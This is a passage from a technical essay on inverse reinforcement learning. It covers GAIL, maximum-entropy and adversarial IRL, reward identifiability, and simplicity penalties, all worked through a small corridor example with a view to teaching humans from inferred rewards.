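sum over s, a of (ρ_π − ρ_πE) · c  −  ψ(c)

The largest value this can take, over all cost functions c, depends only on the difference between the two sets of counts. Mathematicians call it the convex conjugate of ψ and write it ψ\*. Inferring a cost and then planning with it therefore gives the policy that minimises

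ψ\*(ρ_π − ρ_πE) − H(π)

There is no cost function left in this expression. The penalty on the reward has become a measure of how far the learner's behaviour is from the expert's, and an algorithm can minimise it directly, without ever producing a reward. Different penalties correspond to different measures:

| Penalty ψ on the cost function | What the learner's policy has to do |
|---|---|
| Constant | Match the expert's counts exactly |
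| Zero for weighted sums of chosen features with weights of total length at most 1, infinite for anything else | Come as close as possible to the expert's feature expectations |
| β times the sum of absolute costs | Keep every count within β of the expert's |
| Ho and Ermon's own penalty | Minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between distributions |

The third row follows from the definition of ψ\*. It shows that a sparsity penalty of this kind lets the learner stray further from the expert as β grows. A penalty on the number of non-zero values isn't convex, so the result doesn't cover it.

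Ho and Ermon describe IRL as the dual of a matching problem. In the dual, each constraint has a multiplier, and with the right multipliers the unconstrained optimum satisfies all the constraints. As the table also shows, the inferred cost is a list of these multipliers, one for each move in each state. Together they constrain a planner's behaviour, but the problem doesn't require any one of them to make sense to a person.

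Abbeel and Ng's algorithm corresponds to the second row without the entropy bonus. Its guarantee covers only the mixture of policies, not any single reward. Ho and Ermon warn that unless the expert's true cost is a weighted sum of the features, a policy can do at least as well as the expert on every cost in the family and still behave differently.

### Adversarial imitation and its fading reward

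Exact matching, the first row, is impractical in large tasks. A handful of demonstrations covers few of the possible moves, so most of the expert's recorded counts are zero, and a learner who had to match them could never make a move that wasn't demonstrated. Ho and Ermon chose their penalty to avoid this. The penalty is small when the expert's moves have clearly negative costs and grows without limit as those costs approach zero. It is an average over the expert's data, so it adapts to each set of demonstrations.

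The resulting algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains two neural networks in turn. The discriminator estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state and move came from the learner and not from the expert. The policy network is then updated to lower its total cost, where the cost of each move is log D(s, a), so it makes more of the moves that the discriminator rates as likely to be the expert's. These steps repeat until the discriminator can no longer tell learner and expert apart.

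This works well for imitation. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, and on the harder ones it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On a humanoid body it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's moves by ordinary supervised learning, never got beyond 60 per cent. They used the entropy bonus on only one of the nine tasks. All of these scores measure policies. Ho and Ermon ask why an algorithm that aims to act like the expert should learn a cost function at all, which is a fair question when the imitator is a machine.

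The discriminator is a poor choice for teaching a person, because the final reward becomes less useful as a lesson the better the learner imitates the expert. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and move. In the corridor, every move then earns a reward of −log 0.5, or about 0.69. A novice who received these points would collect 2.4 by walking from cell 1 to the exit and 6.9 by wandering forever.

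Earlier in training, the discriminator carries information, but only about how the expert differs from the learner's policy at that moment. A person who makes different mistakes would need a different discriminator. This is another reason Rucker and colleagues needed a standalone reward.

GAIL is still a common starting point. For example, *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation among several agents, restates the same objective and matching form.

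### Maximum entropy IRL

Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum entropy IRL in 2008, and it does return a reward. It assumes that an expert takes a path with a probability that grows exponentially with the path's total reward. When moves have certain outcomes,

probability of a path ∝ exp(total reward along the path)

An expert who follows this rule prefers good paths, often makes small mistakes and rarely makes large ones. The algorithm finds the reward that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. Fu and colleagues derive the direction of each improvement, which is the difference between the expert's totals and those the current reward predicts. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the fit stops when the predicted feature totals equal the expert's. As long as no feature duplicates another, only one set of weights achieves this.

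We can fit such a reward to the corridor if we ignore discounting and use one feature, the number of moves. Suppose that experts who start in cell 1 take five moves on average, where the shortest path takes four. The fitted reward is then about −1.32 for each move, and it predicts that 56 per cent of walks take the shortest path. The rule "each move loses 1.32 points" is easy to understand because we allowed only one feature, not because of the entropy assumption. With a separate feature for each of the eight moves, many rewards would fit equally well under the same method, and we would have to choose among them.

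Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that the formula for paths also tacitly treats the expert as myopic, choosing each move by its immediate reward alone. This claim seems too strong for tasks like the corridor, where each move has only one possible outcome. Without discounting, the values of the intermediate cells cancel along a path, as the potentials do in the shaping theorem, so an expert who plans ahead produces the same path probabilities.

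### What a policy penalty rules out

Entropy is only one possible penalty on a policy. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a whole family of them, and the "regularized" in their title refers to the policy. They penalise the action probabilities in each state with a function Ω, so the learner maximises

expected discounted sum of [ r(s, a) − Ω(π(·|s)) ]

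Ω must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. For the entropy bonus, Ω is the sum of p log p over the actions, where p is each action's probability.

A strongly convex penalty makes the optimal policy unique, because if two different policies tied for best, a blend of them would do better than either. This removes the degenerate solutions of ordinary IRL, such as a constant reward that explains every expert in a task that never ends. With the penalty, a constant reward in such a task explains only one policy. For the entropy bonus, that policy chooses every move with equal probability.

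The reward of eight zeros also stops explaining the corridor expert, for a slightly different reason. A learner with this reward collects only the entropy bonus, and it collects more by staying in the corridor. In cell 4, it takes the exit less than once in 200 visits.

Jeon and colleagues also give a formula for a reward that explains any given expert:

t(s, a) = Ω′(s, a) − average of Ω′(s, ·) + Ω(π_E(·|s))

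Here Ω′(s, a) is the slope of the penalty with respect to the probability of action a, and all the terms on the right are taken at the expert's policy. Suppose a learner with policy π receives this reward. In each state, its average reward less its own penalty equals

−[ Ω(π) − Ω(π_E) − slope of Ω at π_E × (π − π_E) ]

The bracket is the gap between the bowl-shaped function Ω and its tangent at the expert's policy. Ω lies above this tangent except where they touch, so the gap is zero when the learner's probabilities equal the expert's and positive otherwise. The learner therefore does best by copying the expert in every state. The formula doesn't contain the transition probabilities or the discount factor, so one can calculate the reward from the expert's policy alone.

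Another penalty from the same family, (sum of p²) − 1, gives action a the reward 2p(a) − 1 − (sum of p²). For the expert who always steps right, the reward is 0 for every right move and −2 for every left move. This reward is easy to read, and it restates the expert's policy as numbers.

### The log-policy reward

With the entropy bonus, the slope Ω′ is log p + 1, and the formula reduces to t(s, a) = log π_E(a|s). This is one solution among many, and we can derive all of them. Let λ be the weight on the entropy bonus. The optimal policy then has the form

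π(a|s) = exp( [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / λ )

where Q and V are the action value and state value with the entropy bonus included. Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so we can replace Q and rearrange:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · expected V(s′)

Cao and colleagues prove that, for any function V of the state, the reward on the left makes π the optimal policy and V its value function. They also show that no other rewards make π optimal. The corridor's reward consists of eight numbers, and the expert's policy provides one number per cell, because the two probabilities in each cell must add up to 1. That leaves four numbers free, the value of V in each cell.

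If we set V to 0 everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a|s), which is the policy on a different scale. One example is an expert who pursues the corridor's goal reward with a small entropy bonus, λ = 0.05. This expert nearly always steps right but is a little less reliable far from the exit.

| Cell | Probability of stepping right | Log-policy reward, right | Log-policy reward, left | Advantage reward, left |
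|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | −0.013 | −0.075 | −0.073 |
| 2 | 0.94 | −0.003 | −0.143 | −0.154 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −0.002 | −0.169 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.001 | −0.189 | −0.190 |

The log-policy reward is almost the same as the advantage reward, and the two become equal as λ shrinks to zero, so a novice who uses it doesn't need to plan either. But someone who has the expert's policy could simply tell the novice to step right. If V is instead the expert's value function, the same formula gives the goal reward. The entropy bonus provides no basis for choosing between the log-policy reward and the goal reward.

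Jeon and colleagues tested their rewards by training new agents on them from scratch, which is close to testing whether a reward works on its own. The first test was a choice among four options, two of which the expert never took. A network that represented the reward through a policy recovered the rewards for those two options, but an ordinary neural network did not. In a larger task with eight directions of movement and three targets, new agents came about as close to the expert as behavioural cloning did. The rewards failed in simulated walking and running, where actions are continuous. The original learners matched the expert's score in three of the four tasks, but new agents trained on the finished reward did not closely match the expert's behaviour.

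### Adversarial IRL and changed surroundings

Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that would still work when the surroundings change. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), gives GAIL's discriminator a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [ exp f(s, a) + π(a|s) ]

Here D is the probability that a move came from the expert. When the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But this requires exp f to equal π, so f = log π(a|s). The discriminator therefore still contains a usable function at the end of training. Unfortunately, that function is the log-policy reward, which Fu and colleagues call "heavily entangled" because it scores each action by what was optimal in the surroundings where the expert acted.

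They therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h has the form of a shaping potential, and g depends on the state alone. The aim is for h to absorb everything to do with planning and leave the expert's goals in g. Fu and colleagues prove that this happens, up to constants, if each move has only one possible outcome, the true reward depends only on the state, and chains of links join all the states. Two states are linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state. The corridor meets the condition on chains only because a learner can bump into the wall and stay in cell 1. Otherwise, no chain would join the odd cells to the even ones.

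Fu and colleagues inferred a reward in one setting and trained a new policy on it in another. In a small maze, they moved an opening to the other side between training and testing. Only policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that could depend on the action encouraged the old route, which was now blocked. The researchers also disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. With AIRL's state-only reward, the robot learned a new crawl and scored 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for a policy GAIL learned by imitation.

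A reward that depends only on the state cannot penalise effort or distinguish two actions directly. On a running task where the surroundings stayed the same, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 without that restriction. The choice of learning algorithm inside AIRL also seems to matter. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares several and recommends a hybrid of two.

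Removing the shaping may not make a reward better for teaching. Fu and colleagues remove it because it can mislead a learner in a different environment, but they note that it can speed up learning in the original one. The shaped reward may therefore be better for a person who will always face the same corridor. If a wall might be moved, the person needs the unshaped reward that AIRL is designed to recover, as well as the ability to plan with it.

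### When several experts settle the reward

One expert's policy leaves one number per state in the reward undetermined. Cao and colleagues show that adding a second expert's policy determines the reward up to an added constant if both experts pursue the same reward but have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments.

The corridor shows how this works. Suppose a second expert has the same reward and the same λ but a γ of 0.5 instead of 0.9. Each expert alone is consistent with a four-number family of rewards. When we write out the eight equations that a reward must satisfy to belong to both families, only the true goal reward is left. The less patient expert cares less about what lies beyond the next cell, so the difference between the two experts' habits reveals how much of each preference comes from the future. (Even the constant is settled here, because an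 episode that ends at cell 5 leaves no later rewards to shift.)

A small change in the environment reveals much less about the reward. Suppose the second expert also has a γ of 0.9, but a step left from cell 4 now slides to cell 2. Only one of the eight moves has changed, so the second expert adds one useful equation, and three of the four numbers remain free. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general condition in terms of shaping. The reward remains ambiguous as long as some non-trivial pair of potentials alters it in the same way in both environments.

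*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a computable test. It combines the two experts' transition probabilities and discount factors into one matrix and checks its rank, the number of independent columns. The reward can be determined up to a constant exactly when the rank is one less than twice the number of states.

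They also prove that sometimes no number of experts is enough. Suppose the state includes something that changes by itself, such as the weather or a stock price. Nobody can bring the sun out, so a reward for sunny days doesn't change what anyone does, and behaviour can't reveal whether the reward is there. This is harmless when a machine uses the inferred reward, but a person who sees the points might reasonably wonder why the score goes up when the clouds clear. Only a penalty on the reward itself would remove such points.

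### Finite demonstrations

These results assume that the observer knows each expert's exact probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that inference from demonstrations alone can go badly wrong. Their example has two states and two actions, and the true reward is 1 for being in state 1. In the first expert's environment, the actions have no effect. In the second expert's environment, one action in state 0 very slightly changes the odds of moving to state 1. The example passes the rank test, because any difference is enough to pass. But neither expert has much reason to prefer one action to the other, so the reversed reward, −1 for being in state 1, explains both experts' behaviour almost perfectly.

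The mistake shows up in a third environment, where a learner in state 1 can choose whether to stay. With the example's settings (γ = 0.9 and λ = 1), a learner with the true reward leaves state 1 about 34 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a learner with the reversed reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the pass-or-fail test with the angle between two surfaces, one for each expert. Each surface is flat, passes through the true reward, and contains the rewards consistent with that expert's behaviour. The rewards consistent with both experts lie where the surfaces meet. If the surfaces are nearly parallel, a small error in each can move this intersection a long way. They prove that the loss in any new environment is at most the error in explaining the two experts, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the angle grows. A reward inferred from a single expert can also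 transfer, but only to environments similar to the original.

The guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.9, rewards no larger than 1 and λ = 1, one part of the multiplying factor for the entropy bonus is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. This is a worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's tests went much better. In a grid where wind pushed one expert north and the other east, transfer improved as stronger wind made the experts' surroundings more different. But they gave the algorithm between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each expert, far more than a human is likely to provide.

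### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the number of demonstrations needed by choosing which environments to collect them in. Their algorithm first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it collects the next demonstration in whichever environment should reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. They prove that the loss then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In an environment outside the available set, some loss can remain however many demonstrations are collected, because the new environment may depend on parts of the reward that none of the others reveal.

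They tested the method on random tasks with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each algorithm 100 demonstrations and measured its worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. The two columns are for training environments that differ from one another by similar amounts and for ones that differ by uneven amounts.

| Method | Worst loss, evenly different | Worst loss, unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
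| IRL, most informative environment each time | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL, one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| GAIL, one environment | 0.266 | 0.961 |

The usual argument for inferring a reward, that it transfers better than a policy, held here only when the demonstrations came from several environments. When they came from a single environment, copying the expert's moves worked better in new ones than inferring a reward and planning with it.

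Another test used 100 random mazes. When the algorithm chose the most informative maze from the start, 20 demonstrations worked as well as 100 demonstrations on mazes taken in turn. It often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls cut off every goal but leave open space to walk in, the expert wanders evenly, which shows that no ordinary cell is worth more than another.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of transferring a reward from one known environment to one known target. According to Villin and colleagues, its guarantees hold for a finite number of demonstrations, but only if the original data cover the situations a learner would meet in the target.

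All these guarantees depend on a model of the expert. In Villin and colleagues' tests, the experts were programs that followed the entropy formula exactly, and the algorithm was given their value of λ. Villin and colleagues' bounds grow as a real expert departs further from the formula. The algorithm might treat a person's hesitation, or a habit unrelated to the task, as evidence of a preference.

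### The true reward may not be the one to show

Suppose two experts are enough to determine the corridor's reward completely. The result is the goal reward, which correctly describes what the experts wanted. But the novice still has to work out a plan from it, which the log-policy reward would make unnecessary.

Both rewards give the same optimal behaviour under the same entropy bonus, so a stronger or weaker bonus would not help a teacher choose between them. A policy penalty determines which behaviour is optimal for a given reward, but it leaves one free number for each state in the inferred reward. Choosing those numbers requires a penalty on the reward, and they determine whether a person sees a single point at the exit, a small penalty for every wrong step, or something less readable than either.

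## Simple rewards: few non-zero values and small changes

An expert's behaviour leaves one free number per state in the reward. Ng and Russell's penalty on the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm) was meant to set those numbers so that the reward is simple. The Gradient shows one of their examples, in which only one state has a non-zero reward. Other measures of simplicity lead to very different rewards on the corridor.

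### Ng and Russell's penalty on the corridor

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate Ng and Russell's method in a form that standard software can solve. It looks for the state rewards R that maximise

sum over states of [ value of the expert's action − value of the next best action ] − λ · sum over states of |R(s)|

among all rewards that make the expert optimal and lie between −R_max and R_max. The problem is convex, so the solver can't get stuck at a second-best answer, whereas KPIRL gave Rucker and colleagues a different reward on each run. Zhu and colleagues care about this because psychologists and neuroscientists may design further experiments around an inferred reward.

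If λ is large enough, the penalty outweighs everything else and the best reward is zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues derive the exact threshold, λ_max, and recommend a λ just below it to get the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere.

One test of the method used a 16 × 16 grid where 10 per cent of moves went in a random direction. The inferred reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would be a perfect match up to scale), and its best policy agreed with the expert's in 94 per cent of cells. In a second test, on a larger grid, the expert chased a single rewarded cell that changed position 48 times. The method was told when each change happened, and it identified every position correctly. In both tests the expert's behaviour was generated from a known reward, and in the second that reward really did have just one non-zero value at a time.

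We can solve the same problem by hand for the corridor, with R_max = 1 and a reward for entering each cell.

| λ | Inferred reward | Does it lead every learner to the exit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.46 | +1 for the exit, −1 for cells 1 to 4 | Yes |
| 0.46 to 0.59 | +1 for the exit, −1 for cells 1 to 3 | Yes |
| 0.59 to 1.62 | −1 for cells 1 to 3 | Yes |
| 1.62 to 1.8 | −1 for cells 1 and 2 | No, cell 4 is a tie |
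| 1.8 to 2 | −1 for cell 1 | No, cells 3 and 4 are ties |
| Above 2 | Nothing | No |

The goal reward doesn't appear at any λ. The simplest non-zero answer is a penalty for entering cell 1, which gives a learner in cell 3 or 4 no reason to leave the corridor. The penalty appears instead of the goal reward because two moves lead into cell 1, the step from cell 2 and the bump against the wall, so one unit of penalty there adds 2 to the total difference between the expert's actions and the alternatives. One unit of reward at the exit adds only 0.588.

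If we also require rewards to be non-negative, the answer is the goal reward for every λ below 0.588. Zhu and colleagues mention this restriction as an option and include it in their code for choosing λ automatically. On the corridor, banning negative rewards does more than the L1 penalty to produce a reward that a person would recognise as the point of the task.

### Measures of simplicity

Besides the L1 norm, researchers use several other measures of simplicity:

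- The number of non-zero values, also called the L0 norm. This is the most literal meaning of "sparse".
- The sum of squares. This penalises one large value more than several small ones with the same total.
- Smoothness, the total change in reward from each move to the next, or the sum of |rₜ − rₜ₊₁| over pairs of consecutive moves.
- Rank, for rewards that change over time. If we write the reward at each moment as a column of numbers, the rank is the smallest number of basic columns from which we can build all the others by weighting and adding.

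The goal reward and the advantage reward (shaped with the optimal value function) never change over time, so both have rank 1 and this measure doesn't distinguish them. The table compares them on the other measures and adds the shaped version of the goal reward with the smallest possible sum of squares. Under this least-squares reward, steps to the right between cells have rewards of −0.06 to −0.08, steps to the left have rewards of −0.09 to −0.12, and the exit has a reward of 0.06.

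| Measure | Goal reward | Advantage reward | Least-squares reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero values | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Sum of absolute values, all moves | 1 | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| Sum of squares, all moves | 1 | 0.094 | 0.063 |
| Total change, all pairs of consecutive moves | 1 | 1.22 | 0.41 |
| Sum of absolute values, expert's moves only | 1 | 0 | 0.277 |

All three rewards produce the same best policy. The least-squares reward is the smoothest, followed by the goal reward and then the advantage reward. The L1 norm ranks the goal and advantage rewards in the opposite order.

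Quadratic penalties are common because they are easy to work with and usually give a single solution. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses least squares to resolve the ambiguity that remains after adding an entropy bonus. But quadratic penalties rarely make a value exactly zero, because shrinking an already small value barely reduces the penalty.

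A penalty can also apply to the weights of chosen features instead of the rewards of individual moves. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) recommends the L1 norm for this purpose, so that only a few of the candidate cost functions remain in the answer. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a quadratic penalty. Their reward scores features such as switching to a new card on the same device after a payment is refused, and fraud analysts use the scores to find suspicious stretches in payment records. The function they minimise, with θ for the weights, is

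θ · (μ_policy − μ_expert) + (λ/2) · (sum of squared weights)

where μ stands for the average features of each. For a fixed policy, the minimum is at θ = (μ_expert − μ_policy)/λ, before He and colleagues clip very large weights. Each weight is thus the remaining difference between the fraudsters and their imitator, scaled by λ. A small weight may mean that fraudsters don't care about a feature, or that the imitator already reproduces it well.

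### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, apply the penalty after the inference, to a reward that some other algorithm has already learned. They wanted to help engineers spot mistakes in learned rewards before using them. Their method has five steps:

1. Take any learned reward r(s, a, s′). The method only needs to be able to look up its values.
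2. Choose which rewards count as equivalent. Jenner and Gleave allow any reward of the form r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), since shaping preserves the best policies.
3. Choose a cost. The sparsity cost is the average of |r| or log(1 + |r|) over a set of moves. The smoothness cost applies the same functions to the difference between consecutive rewards.
4. Adjust Φ by gradient descent until the cost stops falling. In small tasks Φ is a table with one number per state, and in larger ones it is usually a small neural network.
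5. Display the resulting reward in place of the original.

They avoid counting non-zero values directly because gradient descent can't minimise a count, and because noise in a learned reward usually means no equivalent reward is exactly sparse. They also don't treat any single cost function as a definition of readability, since a reward with only two values, one for each half of a map, is easy to read without being sparse. They therefore suggest running the search with several cost functions and letting the user choose among the results.

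When episodes end, the potential of the final state has to be zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) calls this the only requirement on the potential in tasks of finite length. Without it, Φ in the corridor could be −1.11 for cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, which would make the shaped reward for the exit 1 − 1 = 0. The search would then reach an objective value of zero by deleting the reward altogether.

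With Φ fixed at 0 for cell 5, we can solve the L1 search on the corridor exactly. The lowest sum is 0.588, and only the advantage reward achieves it. If we start with the goal reward, which is already about as simple as a reward can be, the method replaces it with four penalties for going the wrong way.

The reward that the search returns also depends on the length of the corridor. The L1 sum of the advantage reward grows with every extra cell, because each adds another wrong move to penalise. It reaches 0.943 with eight cells and 1.039 with nine, while the goal reward's sum stays at 1. The search therefore returns the advantage reward for corridors of five to eight cells and the goal reward for longer ones. The expert wants the same thing in both cases, and a novice would have no idea why one extra cell had changed the reward.

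### What the search recovered

Jenner and Gleave first tried the search on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal square in the corner. They disguised this reward with three potentials: the distance to the goal, its negative, and random numbers. The L1 search returned something close to the original each time. In a second grid, the original reward encouraged a diagonal path to the goal and so had many non-zero values. The search also recovered a similar pattern here, because the disguised versions were even more complicated.

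The grid's size probably helped. It has up to 500 moves, counting staying put, and many of them are mistakes. As in the long corridor, a small penalty for each mistake soon adds up to more than the reward at the goal.

The search helped much less with rewards that an algorithm had learned. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models on the same two grids, some with AIRL and others from comparisons between pieces of behaviour, using only data generated by programs. The search usually made the goal somewhat easier to see in the comparison-based models, but the result was still noisy and hard to understand. The AIRL rewards were further from the true reward, and no potential could correct them.

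Jenner and Gleave argue that the remaining noise suggests the learned reward is not just the true reward plus shaping, since the search could have removed the shaping. A method that hid this noise would make the picture easier to read but less accurate.

They also tried mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It has infinitely many possible moves, so they plotted the reward over time as an expert drove. The search made the curves considerably simpler, especially when the comparisons used to train the model favoured gradual progress, as human judges tend to. The sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost here.

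None of these tests involved human participants. When Jenner and Gleave call a processed reward easy to understand, they are relying on their own judgement of the pictures. A study could have asked people to say what a reward encourages, or to act on it, before and after the search. The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists the method as a way to evaluate reward models.

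### Which moves count

Jenner and Gleave gave all moves equal weight in the grids, but in mountain car they calculated the cost only on the moves they displayed, which were the expert's. The last row of the corridor table shows the effect of counting only the expert's moves. The advantage reward has a cost of 0 and the goal reward has a cost of 1, so the search returns the advantage reward however long the corridor is.

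The problem is worse when people see only the expert's moves. If the expert and the environment are both completely predictable, we can set Φ(s) to the discounted total reward that the expert will collect from s onwards, which makes the shaped reward 0 at every step of the expert's path. This works for any reward, even a badly mistaken one, so the simplest possible display is a flat line at zero, which gives no information about the task. Jenner and Gleave's curves weren't flat, perhaps because their potentials were small networks or linear functions that couldn't represent those totals exactly.

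If people are meant to learn from a reward, the penalty should presumably weight the moves a novice might make, including mistakes. In the corridor, this still leaves a choice between the goal reward and the advantage reward. Penalising the number of non-zero values over all eight moves selects the goal reward, from which a novice can learn what the expert is trying to reach. An L1 penalty over the same moves selects the advantage reward, which shows the novice what to do in each cell.

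Another approach uses a fixed rule to pick one reward from each family of shaped versions. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, choose the one with zero divergence, a physics term for the balance between what flows into a point and what flows out. Without discounting, this is the reward with the smallest sum of squares. The rule always gives a unique answer, which helps when comparing two rewards that may differ only in their shaping. But that answer can still be hard to read. In the corridor, the least-squares reward has eight different non-zero values.

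### Rewards that change a few times, or depend on a few features

Some experts want different things at different times. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, infer a separate reward for every time step, which makes the ambiguity much worse. They reduce it by assuming either that the reward rarely changes or that it is always a mixture of a few unknown features. The first assumption is a form of sparsity in changes over time, so a reward with hundreds of non-zero values counts as simple if it stays the same throughout.

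They assume that the number of steps is finite, that the transition probabilities are known, and that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. As in Cao and colleagues' result, all the rewards that explain such an expert satisfy a set of linear equations. To find the one with the fewest changes, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. It finds the longest final stretch that a constant reward can explain, then does the same for the stretch before it, until it reaches the first step.

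Shehab and colleagues prove that this gives the smallest number of changes and runs in polynomial time, so the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the task. Minimising a count is usually much harder. It works here because whether a constant reward can explain a stretch doesn't depend on the values the algorithm has chosen for later steps. The published proof of this adjusts the reward only at the end of the stretch, which would stop it from being constant. The claim is still true, because adding the same shaping term at every step instead keeps the reward constant.

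The guarantee requires the expert's exact policy. Shehab and colleagues tested inference from demonstrations on a 5 × 5 grid, using ten random rewards that each changed five times in 50 steps. They scored how well the inferred stretches matched the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the average for random guessing.

| Demonstrations | Agreement with the true stretches | Changes found (true number: 5) |
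|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

Eight million demonstrations is a lot for 25 cells. With fewer, the algorithm found fewer changes, because a simpler reward was enough to explain the uncertain data. Shehab and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it does avoid adding changes that the data don't support. But a teacher who sees a reward with one change can't tell whether the expert's aims are simple or there were too few demonstrations to reveal other changes.

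When rewards are mixtures of features, Shehab and colleagues look for the rewards with the lowest rank. Finding these exactly is also hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm, which approximates rank in roughly the way the L1 norm approximates the number of non-zero values. The fewest-changes guarantee doesn't extend to this approximation. In the test, an agent's interest in a home square and a water square varied over time, and the method recovered both features with less noise than an earlier method.

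However, any two independent mixtures of the "home" and "water" features would explain the rewards equally well, so the method doesn't necessarily recover the two separately. Shehab and colleagues aligned their answer with the true features before plotting it. Someone who didn't already know those features couldn't do this, and might see two maps that each combined home and water in some odd proportion.

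The low-rank reward inferred by Shehab and colleagues did transfer well. They gave each method the expert's exact policy, then measured how well the resulting rewards predicted good behaviour in a grid with new barriers. The low-rank reward scored −1.252, close to the true reward's −1.250 (higher is better). Copying the old policy scored −1.285, and the two other IRL methods scored lower still.

### Simple but wrong

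A preference for simplicity is safest when the expert plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann studied observers who must infer both the reward and the way a person plans. According to a review published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they showed that the simplest rewards compatible with the behaviour can be very far from the true one, or even its opposite. In the corridor, someone who walks right may want to reach cell 5 and plan perfectly, or may want to avoid cell 5 and get every decision backwards. Both explanations are short, but a novice who received the second reward and planned normally would walk into the left-hand wall.

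In *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a thesis on automated driving, Koev (2026) objects that sparsity penalties "lack semantic direction". They remove variables without steering the reward towards any particular meaning. Koev instead penalises the squared distance between the inferred reward and a target that the designer chooses, such as one that favours giving way to other drivers. In principle, a teacher could use a readable reward as the target. But the teacher would then need to know already what a readable reward looks like, and a simplicity penalty was supposed to be a way of finding that out.

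### Simple but hard to learn from

The most common complaint about sparse rewards is that they are hard to learn from. Murphy describes shaping as a way to combat this difficulty, and cites a proof that, for a learner that keeps a table of values, adding a potential Φ has the same effect as starting with Φ as its initial values. Removing the shaping takes away this head start, which is the complete solution in the case of the advantage reward in the corridor.

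Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that two rewards with the same best policy may be very different to learn from, so a learner trained on the original reward may not behave as engineers would expect from the simplified one. They can accept this because the engineers who use their display want to know what behaviour a reward encourages and don't have to learn the task from it. A sparse reward is good for that purpose because it separates the aim from the advice on how to achieve it, and the aim remains valid even when somebody opens a wall and makes the advice out of date.

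How much this helps a novice depends on what the novice can see and plan. Someone who has a map of the corridor needs only the goal reward, and one number is easier to remember than four. With the same reward, someone who is in the dark and receives only the points gets no information until they reach the exit. If they choose each move by tossing a coin, they will take 20 moves on average to get there from cell 1. The advantage reward would correct them at the first wrong step. The simplicity measures don't reflect this difference between users because they depend only on the numbers in the reward.

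## Rewards written as features, decision trees or program code

A simplicity penalty affects only a reward's numbers. Designers can also restrict the form in which the reward is written, so that the search considers only weighted sums of named features, small decision trees or short programs. Researchers call such rewards interpretable, meaning that a person can read them and see what they encourage. A learner must also be able to apply the reward while doing the task.

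### Weighted sums of named features

The oldest restriction of this kind makes the reward a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w₁ · f₁(s, a) + w₂ · f₂(s, a) + …

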